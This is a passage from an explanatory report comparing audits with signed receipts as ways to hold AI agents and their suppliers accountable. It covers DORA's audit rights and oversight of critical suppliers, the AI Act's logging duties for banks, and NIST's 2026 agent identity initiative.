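These rights go to the overseer, whereas the agreements under Article 25(4) are made with the company that sold the agent. A bank also can't lawfully accept a contract for a critical function without these rights, so it has good reason to insist on them. The design firm has no such legal backing. But the full audit rights don't cover less important functions, and DORA defines digital services as ones provided on an ongoing basis, so an agent's single call to a public tool server may well fall outside that definition.

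DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose these suppliers, and one of the three takes the lead for each. The lead authority can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the supplier. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that was mainly a developer of AI models.

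The AI Act relies on financial law for some of its duties. Under Article 26, a bank that deploys a high-risk system must keep the system's logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

### Audits compared with signatures

An auditor at the mail service can look for information that no reply or receipt would reveal, such as old invoices in the service's storage, the age of its backups and the names of subcontractors that receive customers' data. The auditor can also compare the service's delivery queue with the receipts it has issued to look for emails without receipts.

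An auditor sees only the systems that the service reveals or that the auditor discovers. The service may know when the visit is coming and clean up beforehand. Audits also rely on samples. If the service sends a million emails a day and the auditor examines 500 chosen at random from the day invoice 1047 was sent, the chance that the invoice is among them is one in 2,000.

A signed receipt for invoice 1047 doesn't depend on that kind of luck, and the firm can use it years later without the service's permission.

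Signed receipts and audits would work best together. A contract could require the mail service to sign a receipt for every email and let an auditor check that none were missing. If customers already had their receipts, the service couldn't rewrite those entries before the auditor arrived. DORA would put a bank in a strong position to negotiate such a contract. The bank's auditors would also have a right of access required by law, unlike the outside evaluators that some model providers admit by agreement. But DORA doesn't require suppliers to sign individual records.

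### NIST's work on agents in the United States

American work on the same problem is voluntary and at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). By then, NIST had asked for information on the security of agents and published a draft paper on their identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026).

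The paper proposes a demonstration of how companies could identify their agents and control what they may do. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Shaping the future of AI security* that NIST plans to build it in a laboratory with products already on the market and turn the results into a practical guide. On its page about the paper, NIST (2026) also asked for comments on auditing and non-repudiation, which means preventing a party from later denying what it did. Signed receipts are meant to provide non-repudiation, so the guide could eventually help suppliers settle on a common format for them.

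NIST accepted comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a 10 November conference talk about the next steps. This is a lot of interest in a draft. National Law Review suggests that the initiative may become the most consequential federal one yet for autonomous AI, but that is still only a prediction.

None of this work is binding so far. NIST's paper doesn't require a mail service in the United States to identify the agents that call it, log their requests or sign a receipt. If NIST finishes the guide, a large customer could contractually require the mail service to follow it for that customer.
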